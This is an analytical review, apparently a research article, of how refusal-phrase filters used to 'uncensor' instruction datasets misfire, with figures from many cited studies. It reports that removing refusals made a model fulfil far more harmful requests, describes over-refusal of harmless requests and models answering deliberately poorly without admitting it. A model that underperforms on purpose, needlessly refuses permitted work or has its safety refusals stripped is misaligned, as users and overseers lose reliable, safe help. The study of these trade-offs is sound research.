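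Hartford's own example of a row to remove is less debatable, since few developers would want to keep the answer. The user set a puzzle about a spy who wants to hide "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations, and the model declined to assist with espionage.

The 21.5% is the share of rows deleted, and Willison didn't count how many of those were deleted by mistake. The method was at least as wasteful on longer conversations. In *Dataset warning*, the user polymer asked about another of Hartford's datasets, and Hartford confirmed that a single match removed the whole conversation. He asked for ideas for deleting less, but he didn't want to cut individual answers because that would leave an unnatural conversation. He also decided against rewriting the answers because he thought that would add his own bias.

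### A count from real training data

*CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) provides a count for OpenOrca that is missing for WizardLM. OpenOrca has 4.2 million rows in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered tasks from an older academic collection, many of them reading-comprehension questions. An LLM judge classified every row five times by whether the answer attempted the request or withheld what the user had asked for. All five labels were compliance for 94.75% of rows and noncompliance for 1.28%, and the labels were mixed for the rest.

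The researchers then ran a widely used list of 13 refusal phrases over the same rows. It flagged 29,163 of them, and 81% of those had been judged compliant in all five readings. Among rows with a unanimous label, the list had a precision of 12.6% and a recall of 6.3%, which means it missed about 94% of the noncompliant answers. The XSTest list flagged five times as many rows and had a recall of 15.9%, but its precision was 7.1%.

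The 13-phrase list wrongly flagged only about 23,600 of 4.01 million compliant answers, or 0.6%. But it caught only about one in sixteen of the noncompliant answers, so the false alarms still greatly outnumbered the correct matches.

Part of the low recall comes from the definition. Glass and Miron count an answer as noncompliant if it withholds the requested content for any reason, including "The context does not provide an answer to the question." Many developers wouldn't call that a refusal. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was given the same instructions and agreed with only 19.5% of a sample of the unanimous noncompliance labels. Most of the disagreements were about answers of this kind. If that percentage holds for all the rows unanimously labeled noncompliant, about 10,500 of them are refusals by the second judge's narrower standard. The phrase list flagged about 3,400 of the unanimously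 labeled rows, so its recall for these narrower refusals would be at most about 32%.

A narrower definition of refusal can't improve the list's precision, because it can only turn correct matches into false positives. The judge's mistakes matter more, although in a hand-labelled sample a person agreed with 97.3% of its unanimous compliance labels and 86.7% of its unanimous noncompliance labels. Answers containing "I cannot" are probably harder to judge than average, but the judge would have to be wrong about more than 40% of the 23,600 false positives for the list's precision to reach 50%.

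Even a filter that removed every noncompliant answer and nothing else would shift OpenOrca slightly towards reasoning tasks and longer answers. The noncompliance rate was 2.06% in the part of the dataset with reading-comprehension tasks but 0.14% in the part with step-by-step reasoning. Noncompliant answers averaged 216 characters, against 504 for compliant ones.

### The kinds of useful answer that disappear

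The entries in this table come from the list behind the WizardLM deletions, and the answers are invented.

| Kind of answer | Example | Matching entry | Aim that would justify deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "I'm sorry, do you mean the 2019 contract or the 2021 one?" | "I'm sorry," | Discarding unclear requests |
| Honest limit | "I cannot check today's train times from here." | "I cannot" | Removing every refusal |
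| Condolence | "I'm sorry, fourteen years is a long time to share a house with a dog." | "I'm sorry," | Reducing the share of apologies |
| Apology letter | "Dear Ms Okafor, I'm sorry, we sent your order to the wrong address." | "I'm sorry," | None |
| Fiction | "'I'm an honest thief,' said the magpie." | "I'm an" | None |
| Full answer with a disclaimer | "As an AI I have no garden, but late winter is a good time to prune roses." | "As an AI" | Removing statements about being an AI |
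| Ordinary advice | "Keep the email short and respectful." | "respectful" | None |

These losses are uneven across a dataset. A filter with "I'm sorry," on its list will remove few programming answers but could remove much of the data on grief or customer service. The average loss might look small even when the model is trained on almost no letters of apology.

Phrase filters can remove questions on some topics more than others, as one example from evaluation data shows. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) put 15,000 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit to four open models and discarded answers that matched patterns such as "as an AI", "I don't have" and "I cannot experience". This left 11,515 questions, 23% fewer. The lost questions were typically about personal experiences, emotions or physical sensations.

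The researchers report no check for false positives. They considered it appropriate for the models to decline these questions, but "I don't have" would also match a reasonable answer such as "I don't have a favourite smell, but many people love rain on dry ground". The same number of questions remained for all four models, so a match in one model's answer probably removed the question for all of them. If so, the filter flagged an average of between 6% and 23% of each model's answers, depending on how often it flagged different models' answers to the same question.

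The deletions did limited damage in this study because the researchers wanted to compare substantive answers. In training data, the same deletions would remove most examples of how to respond when a user asks what the model feels.

### Topic words on the list

One published version of the WizardLM list has more than 200 entries, including all those that Willison quotes. Some, such as "I cannot assist" and "my guidelines", suggest a refusal. Others are everyday words and phrases, such as "keep in mind", "Please note" and "regulations". Still others are topics, such as "lgbt", "transgender", "feminism", "racism", "domestic violence", "communist" and "capitalism". An answer explaining the difference between communist and socialist parties would match the list even if it was neutral.

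The program published with this version is case-sensitive, so "lgbt" would miss the usual spelling, "LGBT", while "transgender" would match as intended. The program Hartford ran may have handled case differently.

The topic words fit Hartford's aim, which was to remove biased answers as well as refusals. He believed that ChatGPT's answers had a "liberal and progressive political bias" and that models trained on them would inherit it. But a topic word matches answers about a subject whether or not they are biased. A reader of his post asked how anyone could identify biased answers automatically, and whether removing them would just add a bias in another direction.

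The user mdegans challenged the practice on several discussion pages. On one about an OpenOrca release, mdegans asked whether the developers had removed only phrases like "As an AI Language Model" or also words such as "LGBT" and "feminism". According to an answer mdegans received on Discord and added to the post, they had filtered out refusals without targeting minorities. In *Bigoted dataset*, on a page about a different model, mdegans accepted removing AI disclaimers but objected to removing minorities from the data.

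In another thread that mdegans started, a defender of the lists replied that the topic words were there to remove GPT-4's political bias. The trained model would then keep whatever bias its base model had on those subjects, which the defender thought preferable. But mdegans argued that the deleted rows could have corrected the base model's biases. Nobody in these threads counted how many rows the topic words had removed.

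Topic words are hard to justify as a way of finding refusals. A refusal that mentions feminism usually also contains a phrase such as "I cannot", so adding "feminism" to the list catches few extra refusals, but it removes every history answer about votes for women that uses the word. *Better Uncensored*, a project by a critic of the older lists, offers classifiers that detect refusals and moralizing without targeting particular subjects, and it tries to recover messages that the lists would discard.

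### An earlier word list and text about minorities

Researchers have measured this kind of loss more carefully in the web text used for pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines C4, a large collection of English web pages. C4's makers had excluded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

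The researchers grouped 100,000 excluded pages by subject. Groups of largely sexual material made up only 31% of the pages, and other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms they tested, those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with exclusion. In a hand-checked sample of 50 pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage.

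The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. These categories are rough because a statistical model trained on tweets assigned them. The researchers recommended against using blocklists to build datasets from the web.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the same word list to web pages from 2024, deleting sentences instead of whole pages. It removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, compared with 3% for women and 1.6% for men of post-colonial origin. Some of the gap between women and men arose because the list was working as intended, since the most common occupation among the removed Western women was pornographic actor. A list of hate-speech terms removed less than 1% of mentions in every group.

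None of these percentages applies directly to the WizardLM filter, which used a different list and searched a chatbot's answers. The C4 list removed harmless text about minorities because the text contained sexual or abusive words. The WizardLM list includes the names of some of these groups, so a similar loss would be less surprising with that filter.

### Refusals without stock phrases

The unwanted answers a list keeps are harder to notice, because nobody reviews rows the filter didn't flag. In Li and colleagues' study of harmful requests, 10% of models' refusals were implicit on average. Explicit refusals can also escape a list of apologies, because about half of the models rarely or never apologised.

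Models can word their replies to the same request very differently. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, shows three replies to a request for a deceptive message from a fake recruiter. GPT-4.1 refused in one sentence beginning "Sorry, I can't assist", and Claude 3.7 also opened with an apology. Gemini 2 began "Okay, this is a dangerous and unethical request."

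A prefix rule with ordinary refusal phrases would miss Gemini's reply. The long WizardLM list would catch it, but because of overly broad entries such as "unethical".

Implicit refusals have no such opening to add to the list. The labelling instructions in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* give three examples: a lecture, a redirection to other resources, and a safer alternative offered without saying no. Implicit refusals are becoming more important as developers train models to give them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the method behind GPT-5's safety behaviour, describes rewarding a model for being as helpful as it safely can. GPT-5 gives fewer flat refusals than the earlier model o3, and more safe redirections and partial answers without usable details. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research with similar goals.

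Suppose a user asks for a homemade firework recipe, and the model instead explains why different metals burn in different colours and recommends a public display. The answer contains no stock refusal phrase, so a phrase list would keep it. A developer building a chemistry dataset might want the answer, but it's a false negative for one who wants only answers that fulfil the request. Glass and Miron's labelling rules would also count it as noncompliance, because it substitutes related material for what the user asked for. They would count it as compliance if it gave the recipe and left out only one minor part.

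*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* shows how differently one list can behave on two recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a list of refusal openings with judged outcomes on 7,664 requests:

| Model | Refusal rate by phrase list | Refusal rate by judgment | What the model often did |
|---|---|---|---|
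| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% | Opened with a refusal phrase, then answered |
| Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% | Refused in a conversational way |

At least 36% of the flagged answers from GPT-5 mini were not refusals, even if the list caught every real refusal. For Opus 5, the list caught at most 61% of refusals, even if every match was correct. A developer who applied this list to answers from both models would lose useful answers from GPT-5 mini and keep refusals from Opus 5.

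Opus 5 also had a separate input classifier that blocked 794 of the requests, including 517 that outside sources had labelled harmless. The model itself wrote 790 refusals. A blocked request could appear in the dataset as an empty answer or an error message, depending on how the developer's software records it, so the filter needs a separate check for these.

A deliberately poor answer would be even harder to detect, because a source model that did a task badly without admitting it would leave no phrase for the filter to match. Glass and Miron's rules would also class the answer as compliance, because they count any attempt as compliance, however wrong it is.

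### Harmful requests after filtering

When a dataset contains harmful requests, a refusal filter deletes the rows where the source model refused and keeps the rows where it complied. Suppose a dataset has 100 harmful requests, of which the source model refused 70 and complied with 30. A filter with 90% recall removes 63 of the refusals, leaving 7 refusals and 30 harmful answers.

The number of harmful answers hasn't changed, and their share of the whole dataset is still about 0.3%. But among the rows with harmful requests, the share in which the model complied has gone from 30% to 81%. If *c* is the share before filtering and *r* is the filter's recall, and the filter removes none of the harmful answers, then

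share after filtering = *c* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*))

| Compliance before filtering | After a filter with 56.4% recall | After a filter with 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 34% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 70% | 84% | 96% |

A better filter makes the imbalance worse because it removes more of the refusals. The 56.4% in the table is the recall of the HarmBench list on SPIKE-Bench. The bottom row is realistic for some source models. Kim and Kim found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful test set. In ordinary instruction data, harmful requests are rarer and often milder, so a source model's compliance rate could be quite different there.

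A broad phrase list also removes some harmful answers, but it keeps the wrong ones. If 12 of 30 harmful answers include a warning with the word "illegal", a list containing that word deletes those 12 and leaves the 18 that give the same sort of help without any warning.

No published audit appears to have measured this imbalance in a real instruction dataset. Glass and Miron's labels aren't enough to measure it, because they record whether an answer complied but not whether the request was harmful. A developer could measure it by also labelling which requests are harmful, then counting the refusals and compliant answers to those requests before and after filtering. The developer could also use these labels to delete every row with a harmful request, as the Olmo developers did for part of WildChat, but would then need another source of safety examples.

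## What filtering does to the trained model

Few experiments compare a model trained on a full dataset with one trained on the same data after phrase filtering. Most of the evidence comes from studies that added, removed or reworded refusals in some other way. These studies can show how refusals in the training data affect a model, but not the effect of a phrase list's mistakes.

### The claim that refusals harm ability

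Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Poison of Alignment* that refusals make a model worse at unrelated tasks. They combined conversations from their own chatbot app with a public dataset called Guanaco, then removed "aligned" answers, in which the model was reluctant to give users what they had asked for. This deleted about a third of the data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on the original data and another on the filtered data, and tested both on MMLU (exam questions), BBH (reasoning puzzles), HumanEval (programming) and DROP (reading comprehension).

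| Test | Llama 2 before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all rows | Fine-tuned after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

The researchers concluded that aligned answers act like poison in the data and make scores 4% to 33% worse. The 33% comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. The model fine-tuned with aligned answers solved 15 of them and the model fine-tuned without them solved 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama 2 had solved 23 before any fine-tuning.

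The model also scored higher on DROP before fine-tuning than after either fine-tuning run, so on these two tests the removal only limited the damage from fine-tuning. Removing a similar number of other rows might have done the same. The paper's description suggests that both runs made one pass through the data. If so, the model trained after the removal had about a third fewer training steps in which to lose its existing abilities.

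The MMLU gain is harder to dismiss, because the test has more than 14,000 questions, which puts the standard error of a score at only about 0.4 points, and the model ended up 3.4 points above its starting level. But removing refusals may not have caused the gain. The paper gives no method for detecting aligned answers, and the third that was removed is surprisingly large compared with the 1.28% of clearly noncompliant rows in OpenOrca. Users of a chatbot app probably make more requests that a model declines, but the filtering may also have removed other weak answers or changed the mix of subjects. The app's data is private, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

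A fairer test would compare the removal with deleting the same number of rows at random. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a study of training rows that weaken a model's safety, includes a random-removal control. With a small Qwen model, the study's own filter raised the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 37.2 to 46.1. Random removal raised it to 45.2, so almost none of the gain depended on which rows were removed. The score without any removal was also very uncertain (± 7.4). A small Llama model scored about the same with and without random removal.

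### A direct test of a phrase filter

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* comes closest to a replication. It also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, training one copy on all of Tulu2Mix and another on the version left by its keyword filter, which searched for phrases such as "I apologize, but" and "As an AI language model, I don't have personal". Unlike the 2023 study, it tests a phrase filter itself.

| Measure | All rows | After the phrase filter |
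|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.8 | 49.5 |
| BBH | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Programming problems solved within ten attempts | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| Harmful HarmBench requests fulfilled | 20.8% | 59.1% |
| Toxic answers on ToxiGen | 3.3% | 65.9% |
| Harmful XSTest requests refused | 83.0% | 79.5% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 9.6% | 8.4% |

MMLU didn't improve. BBH rose by 2.6 points, but this may be noise. The researchers also trained six models on the filtered data plus different amounts of safety data, and their BBH scores ranged from 40.8 to 45.9 with no steady trend. Their MMLU scores stayed between 49.1 and 49.7, so a gain as large as the one in the 2023 study would have been noticeable.

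The filter had a much larger effect on safety. The share of harmful HarmBench requests that the model fulfilled nearly tripled. It rose from 0% to 71% for harassment and bullying, but only from 31% to 34% for copyright violations. The largest change was on ToxiGen, which prompts models with hateful statements about minority groups.

The filtered model still refused most of the harmful requests in XSTest. The judge for this test counted warnings as refusals, which may explain part of the difference from HarmBench. The phrase list probably missed some refusals too, since Tulu2Mix includes rows from OpenOrca, where Glass and Miron found that a similar list missed most noncompliant answers.

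In return, the model refused three fewer of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, which is a poor trade for a developer who filters mainly to reduce false refusals.

A small amount of new safety data reversed most of the damage. The researchers took half of the filtered dataset and added 2,000 rows from WildJailbreak, about 1.3% of the new mixture. The share of harmful HarmBench requests fulfilled fell from 69.2% to 6.9%, and refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose only from 7.2% to 7.6%. The model needed more safety data to refuse disguised harmful requests. It fulfilled 72.5% of them with no safety rows, 9.5% with 2,000 and 2.3% with 60,000.

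The added rows must include full answers to harmless requests. When the researchers added only refusals to the full filtered dataset, the trained model refused 54.4% of harmless requests that looked like disguised attacks. When they added both refusals and full answers, it refused 1.6%.

### Starting from a model that already refuses

The WildTeaming models started from a base model without safety training. A finished chat model has already been trained to refuse, but further training on ordinary instruction data can weaken its refusals.

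*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on seven chat models fine-tuned on harmless datasets. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of the main runs that used it, with a median rise of 22 points in harmful compliance. Narrow task data, such as school mathematics, mostly had little effect. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training a small chat model to imitate another model on harmless tasks made the small model more useful but also more likely to help with harmful requests.

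Neither study removed refusals from a dataset, so neither measured the effect of filtering them out. But their results suggest that a chat model's earlier safety training won't reliably make up for refusals missing from the new data.

In the study of seven chat models, harmful compliance varied by up to 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. Any single comparison therefore calls for caution, including the one in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, although its increases of 38 points on HarmBench and 63 on ToxiGen are larger than this variation.

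Developers shouldn't reuse the phrase list to measure such changes. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) used an LLM judge because pattern matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style. If filtering teaches a model to decline without apologising, the phrase list could count this as a drop in refusals.

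### When refusal data costs ability

Later studies mostly don't support the idea that training on refusals makes a model less capable overall. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that removing all the safety datasets from the fine-tuning data mainly changed the safety score and left most skills about the same. Kim and Kim compared different wordings of the same refusals. Without the opening apology, the MMLU score fell by 5.8 points for a Llama model and rose by 4.3 for a Mistral model, but each model's average over six tests changed by less than one point. A change of a few points on MMLU in one small experiment is therefore weak evidence of a general effect.

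Refusal data can still reduce a model's general ability. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they couldn't answer. General ability dropped substantially when the safety training came first, but not when it came second.

Training on safety answers written by another model can also weaken a model's reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests after training on safety answers from a DeepSeek model of similar size. If a developer deletes inherited refusals in order to replace them, the replacements could therefore do more harm than the originals.

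### What a few rows can teach

*Chunky Post-Training* used a keyword search to link Tülu 3's iPhone 13 refusals to a few training rows, and tested cause and effect in another experiment. CoCoNot, one of the datasets used to train Tülu 3, has about 250 rows that correct the false premise in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" After training on them, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

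The researchers trained models on different numbers of these rows and of similar questions about true inventions, all answered correctly. Removing the original rows or adding true examples reduced the mistaken denials, and every model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. A developer could therefore reduce these errors by adding true examples, without deleting any rows. An ordinary refusal list would have missed the original rows because "James Watt did not invent the airplane" contains no stock refusal phrase.

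The paper also reports a cleaner test of removing a stock phrase from the data. More than 100,000 of Tülu 3's training rows, all two-part mathematics problems, end with a hope that the answer is correct, and the trained model copied this ending. When the researchers removed the phrase from every answer, the new model never used it. Models trained on mixtures of edited and unedited rows used it at rates in between. If "As an AI" statements behave the same way, a filter that misses some of them would make them rarer in the trained model but not eliminate them.

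Tülu 3 went through two more stages of training after fine-tuning. The researchers measured several learned habits after each stage. Some grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally didn't disappear, so developers can't rely on later training to remove habits the model learned from examples a filter missed.

### Apologies, explanations and false refusals

In the experiment that produced the balloon refusal, Kim and Kim compared several wordings of the 256 answers to harmful requests while keeping the requests the same. The table gives results for two of their four models. Each cell has the results for two sets of test requests.

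| Wording of the 256 answers | Llama: harmless requests answered | Llama: harmful requests fulfilled | Mistral: harmless requests answered | Mistral: harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then explanation | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% | 49%, 55% | 1%, 0% |
| Refusal statement at the end | 60%, 54% | 2%, 4% | 60%, 60% | 3%, 2% |
| Refusal statement only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% | 56%, 53% | 5%, 1% |
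| Explanation only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% | 75%, 77% | 4%, 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% | 83%, 85% | 6%, 8% |

Moving the statement from the beginning to the end also helped, though less than removing it. Models answered harmless requests most often when the explanation named the act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", instead of referring to "this kind of behavior". Safety fell slightly. The Mistral model fulfilled almost no harmful requests when trained on the full refusals, but 6% and 8% when trained on the explanations that named the act.

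The fixed wording seems to be part of the problem. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation, the Llama model answered only 44% and 46% of the two sets of harmless requests, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. With 15 different refusal statements instead of one, it answered 55% of both sets. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a published safety dataset of 1,000 rows in which the model's reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!"

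Models can also link the statement to particular words. In another test, the training answers began with a refusal statement only when the request contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". The model trained this way answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% for the model trained only on explanations. The result for "money" is less clear, because the rate fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was attached to "money" but also fell to 42% when it was attached to any of the other four words.

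None of this tests a phrase filter, which would delete the explanation along with the statement. But a phrase list most easily catches refusals with a stock opening, and these caused the most false refusals. A list with modest recall might therefore reduce false refusals by more than its recall suggests. The small improvement in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* gives this idea little support, but that model refused few harmless requests to begin with.

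A filter's false positives could instead make the trained model refuse more harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared two sets of harmless rows to use alongside refusals in safety training: about 22,000 general rows from Alpaca, and 248 rows worded like the harmful requests. Models trained with the general rows refused harmless requests much more often. Answers to harmless questions that sound alarming are therefore especially valuable, and a phrase list with entries such as "illegal" is likely to delete them.

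### Losing honest "I don't know" answers

No study here isolates the effect of deleting answers in which a model admits its limits, but several have examined related changes in training.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that fine-tuning often makes models invent answers to questions beyond their knowledge. In one experiment, fine-tuning a model on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, sharply reduced its honesty. The model's honesty recovered substantially after only 60 training steps on examples that taught honesty. Its internal activity had still differed between questions it could answer and questions it couldn't, and the fine-tuning had mainly damaged its ability to say when it didn't know.

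Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy, can have a similar effect. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), a Qwen model declined 30% of unanswerable mathematics problems before this training and 8% afterwards. Developers who plan to use reinforcement learning have more reason to keep correct "cannot" refusals in the earlier data, though the study didn't test whether a model that learned from them would still refuse afterwards.

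Training a model to decline more often has drawbacks too. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared several ways of matching training answers to what a model knows. The version that refused most often was much better at recognising unanswerable questions, but it also refused some questions needlessly.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) measures this drawback in models that answer questions using retrieved documents. One small model correctly declined 35.7% of unanswerable questions before special training and 89.3% afterwards, but it then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The original model was 43.2% accurate on the 395 answerable questions that the trained model declined, so many of those refusals replaced correct answers.

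### How many refusals to keep

*FinRAG-12B* (2026) directly varied the share of refusals in the training data for a model that answers banking questions from supplied documents. Between 10% and 30% of the rows taught the model to decline when the documents were insufficient. A share of 22% worked best. With too few of these rows, the model gave plausible answers that the documents didn't support, and above 26% it declined too many questions it could have answered.

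Running a phrase filter on that dataset would be a serious mistake. If the filter caught 90% of the refusals and deleted nothing else, their share would fall from 22% to

0.22 × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.22 × 0.9) = 2.7%

which is far below the lowest share the developers tried.

The best share for safety refusals can be much lower. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing the earlier work on safety-tuned Llama models, reports that a model will often answer around 95% of harmful requests safely when these refusals make up about 5% of its training data.

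The best share of refusals in the training data differs between models. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that training on refusals alone made three models refuse more than 80% of harmless requests within ten training steps. Adding ordinary examples reduced these mistaken refusals. When refusals made up 30% of the data, the Arabic model ALLaM refused 28.1% of harmless requests and 94.7% of harmful ones. At 5%, those figures fell to 17.7% and 92.4%. Another Arabic model, Fanar, refused only 79.0% of harmful requests at 5%. The researchers warn that other training settings also varied, so the differences can't be attributed to the share of refusals alone.

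The content of the refusals matters as well as their number. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to refuse harmful political requests. Its average rate of unsafe answers on broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but its refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 2% to 74%. *DataRx* (2026) found that a small number of safety rows from one dataset made fine-tuned models much safer, while adding more rows from another dataset, BeaverTails, made them less safe. The researchers suspect the BeaverTails rows were low quality. A filter that deletes poor refusals could therefore make a model safer, but a phrase list can't distinguish a poor refusal from a good one with the same opening.

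## Combining phrase lists with classifiers, judges and rewriting

A phrase list can't separate two answers that open the same way, but a model that reads the request and the whole answer often can. Developers can use a refusal classifier (a small model trained for this one task) or an LLM judge. Either can replace the phrase list or check the rows the list flags.

### Refusal classifiers

*WildGuard* labels whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. One run can therefore find both the refusals and the harmful answers that a refusal filter would leave in the data. On its developers' full test of refusal detection, WildGuard beat the strongest open alternative by 21.2%, but its lead was about 5% on harmful requests alone. The larger lead is more relevant to instruction data, where most requests are harmless.

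*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, compares many detectors on the same hand-labelled answers. It also fine-tunes Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,640 of these labels to serve as a judge. The table shows each detector's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, and the time it takes for one pass over the benchmark's 440 requests.

| Detector | Kappa | Time per pass |
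|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.37 | About 0 seconds |
| Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier | 0.39 | 13 seconds |
| WildGuard | 0.61 | 13 seconds |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 4 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, prompted only | 0.54 | 18 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 11 seconds |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 0.79 | 260 seconds |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 0.75 | 1,200 seconds |

Fine-tuning mattered more than model size. BERT, a much older and smaller model, came close to GPT-4o after training on a few thousand labels, which a developer could collect while auditing a filter. At these speeds, the Mistral judge would take about 42 minutes to process 100,000 answers of similar length, and BERT would take about 15.

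WildGuard's 0.61 is far below the 0.93 that Joad and colleagues measured for agreement with the annotators' consensus on answers to XSTest requests. Half of the *SORRY-Bench* test answers respond to requests that the researchers had reworded, translated or encoded, and the labelling rule counts nonsense as a refusal because it doesn't fulfil the request. That rule suits a developer who wants to discard failed generations. But the Mistral judge was trained only on answers to unsafe requests, so its agreement is weak evidence of how it would label an answer that asks for a missing photo.

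Nous Research built *Minos v1* for cleaning data and uses it to keep refusals out of its own synthetic answers. The classifier is a version of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, fine-tuned on 387,134 examples. It takes a conversation of up to 8,192 tokens and returns a label with a confidence score. Its refusal label includes refusals from inability. The model card gives no accuracy figures, but natong19, in *Refusal Classifier*, tested it against other classifiers on 2,900 refusals and 2,900 other answers. The last column applies the same error rates to a dataset in which 2% of rows are refusals.

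| Classifier | Refusals caught | Other answers flagged | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minos | 2,782 | 103 | 36% |
| ProtectAI's rejection classifier | 664 | 8 | 63% |
| natong19's own | 2,875 | 25 | 70% |

A good classifier has the same base-rate problem as a phrase list. Minos had a precision of 96% on the balanced test, but if only 2% of rows were refusals, nearly two-thirds of the rows it flagged would be useful answers.

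The test also depends on natong19's very broad definition of refusal, which includes moralizing, disclaimers and unsolicited advice. An answer that agrees to tell a story but notes that the story is fictional is therefore labelled a refusal. This definition suits someone removing every trace of chatbot style, but filtering with it would delete the answer about boiling an egg. ProtectAI's low score may come partly from using a narrower definition. The labels came from a majority vote of classifiers and an LLM judge, which probably favours classifiers that resemble the models used in the vote.

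*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports a smaller check against human labels for 50 answers to harmful requests. The reported percentages imply 25 refusals and 25 other answers. A phrase list caught 9 of the refusals and flagged none of the other answers, while a version of Llama Guard caught 21 refusals but wrongly flagged 3 other answers. These counts are small, but with a false-alarm rate near 12% on a large dataset with few refusals, most of the flagged answers would not be refusals.

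### LLM judges and their mistakes

A developer can change what an LLM judge counts as a refusal by rewriting its instructions. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models draft or improve social media posts, then needed to remove the refusals. They instructed the judge to decide whether the text could itself be a social media post. If it could, it isn't a refusal, even if it moralizes. This keeps posts that say "I'm sorry" or argue against engaging with someone.

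The judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, answered twice for each text, and the researchers removed the text if either answer was "yes". Asking twice catches more refusals but also produces more false alarms, nearly twice as many if the errors are rare and independent. The researchers found that the judge worked better than keyword matching, but they reported no error rates. The refusal rates it measured ranged from 0.07% to 8.89%, depending on the model and task, and most were below 1%.

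Written rules can also settle awkward cases in advance. The Claude Opus 4.7 judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) followed six such rules. Under these rules, an answer that contains only cautions counts as a refusal, and so does one that stays on a harmful topic but leaves out the usable details. An answer that asks for text the user forgot to include is labelled "ambiguous". A filter could send the ambiguous rows to a person, because developers differ on whether to keep clarifying questions.

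Judges cost more than classifiers. At 2024 prices, Von Recum and colleagues estimated about $10 per 1,000 answers for GPT-4o with a long prompt, and the *SORRY-Bench* figure of $3 per pass works out at about $7 per 1,000. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested two government chatbots in Singapore for *Measuring What Matters* and thought a judge worth the extra cost, because one judge could handle the different ways the chatbots declined. They still advise checking any detector against human labels.

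Some judge models refuse to give a verdict. In *SORRY-Bench*, Llama 3 8B declined so often when prompted to reason before deciding that its kappa fell to −0.51, since a missing verdict counted as disagreement. Von Recum and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's o1 out of their comparison for the same reason. Filtering code should therefore treat anything other than a clear "yes" or "no" as an error and retry it. If the code reads every reply except "yes" as "no", it keeps the rows that the judge refused to classify.

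The best-documented judge errors come from *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 26 models survey questions about values, to be answered with a point on a scale. They detected refusals with a phrase search followed by a small judge, Gemma 3 4B. Three annotators then read 500 responses that the judge had labelled refusals. By majority vote, 136 (27%) contained an answer, so the judge's precision in this sample was about 73%. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, so vague definitions are unlikely to explain the result.

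The errors followed three patterns:

- The model said it lacked survey data, then gave a number anyway.
- The researchers had asked it to answer as a resident of a particular country, but it answered as an AI and still gave a number.
- It refused to offer personal opinions, then gave a value as a hypothetical example.

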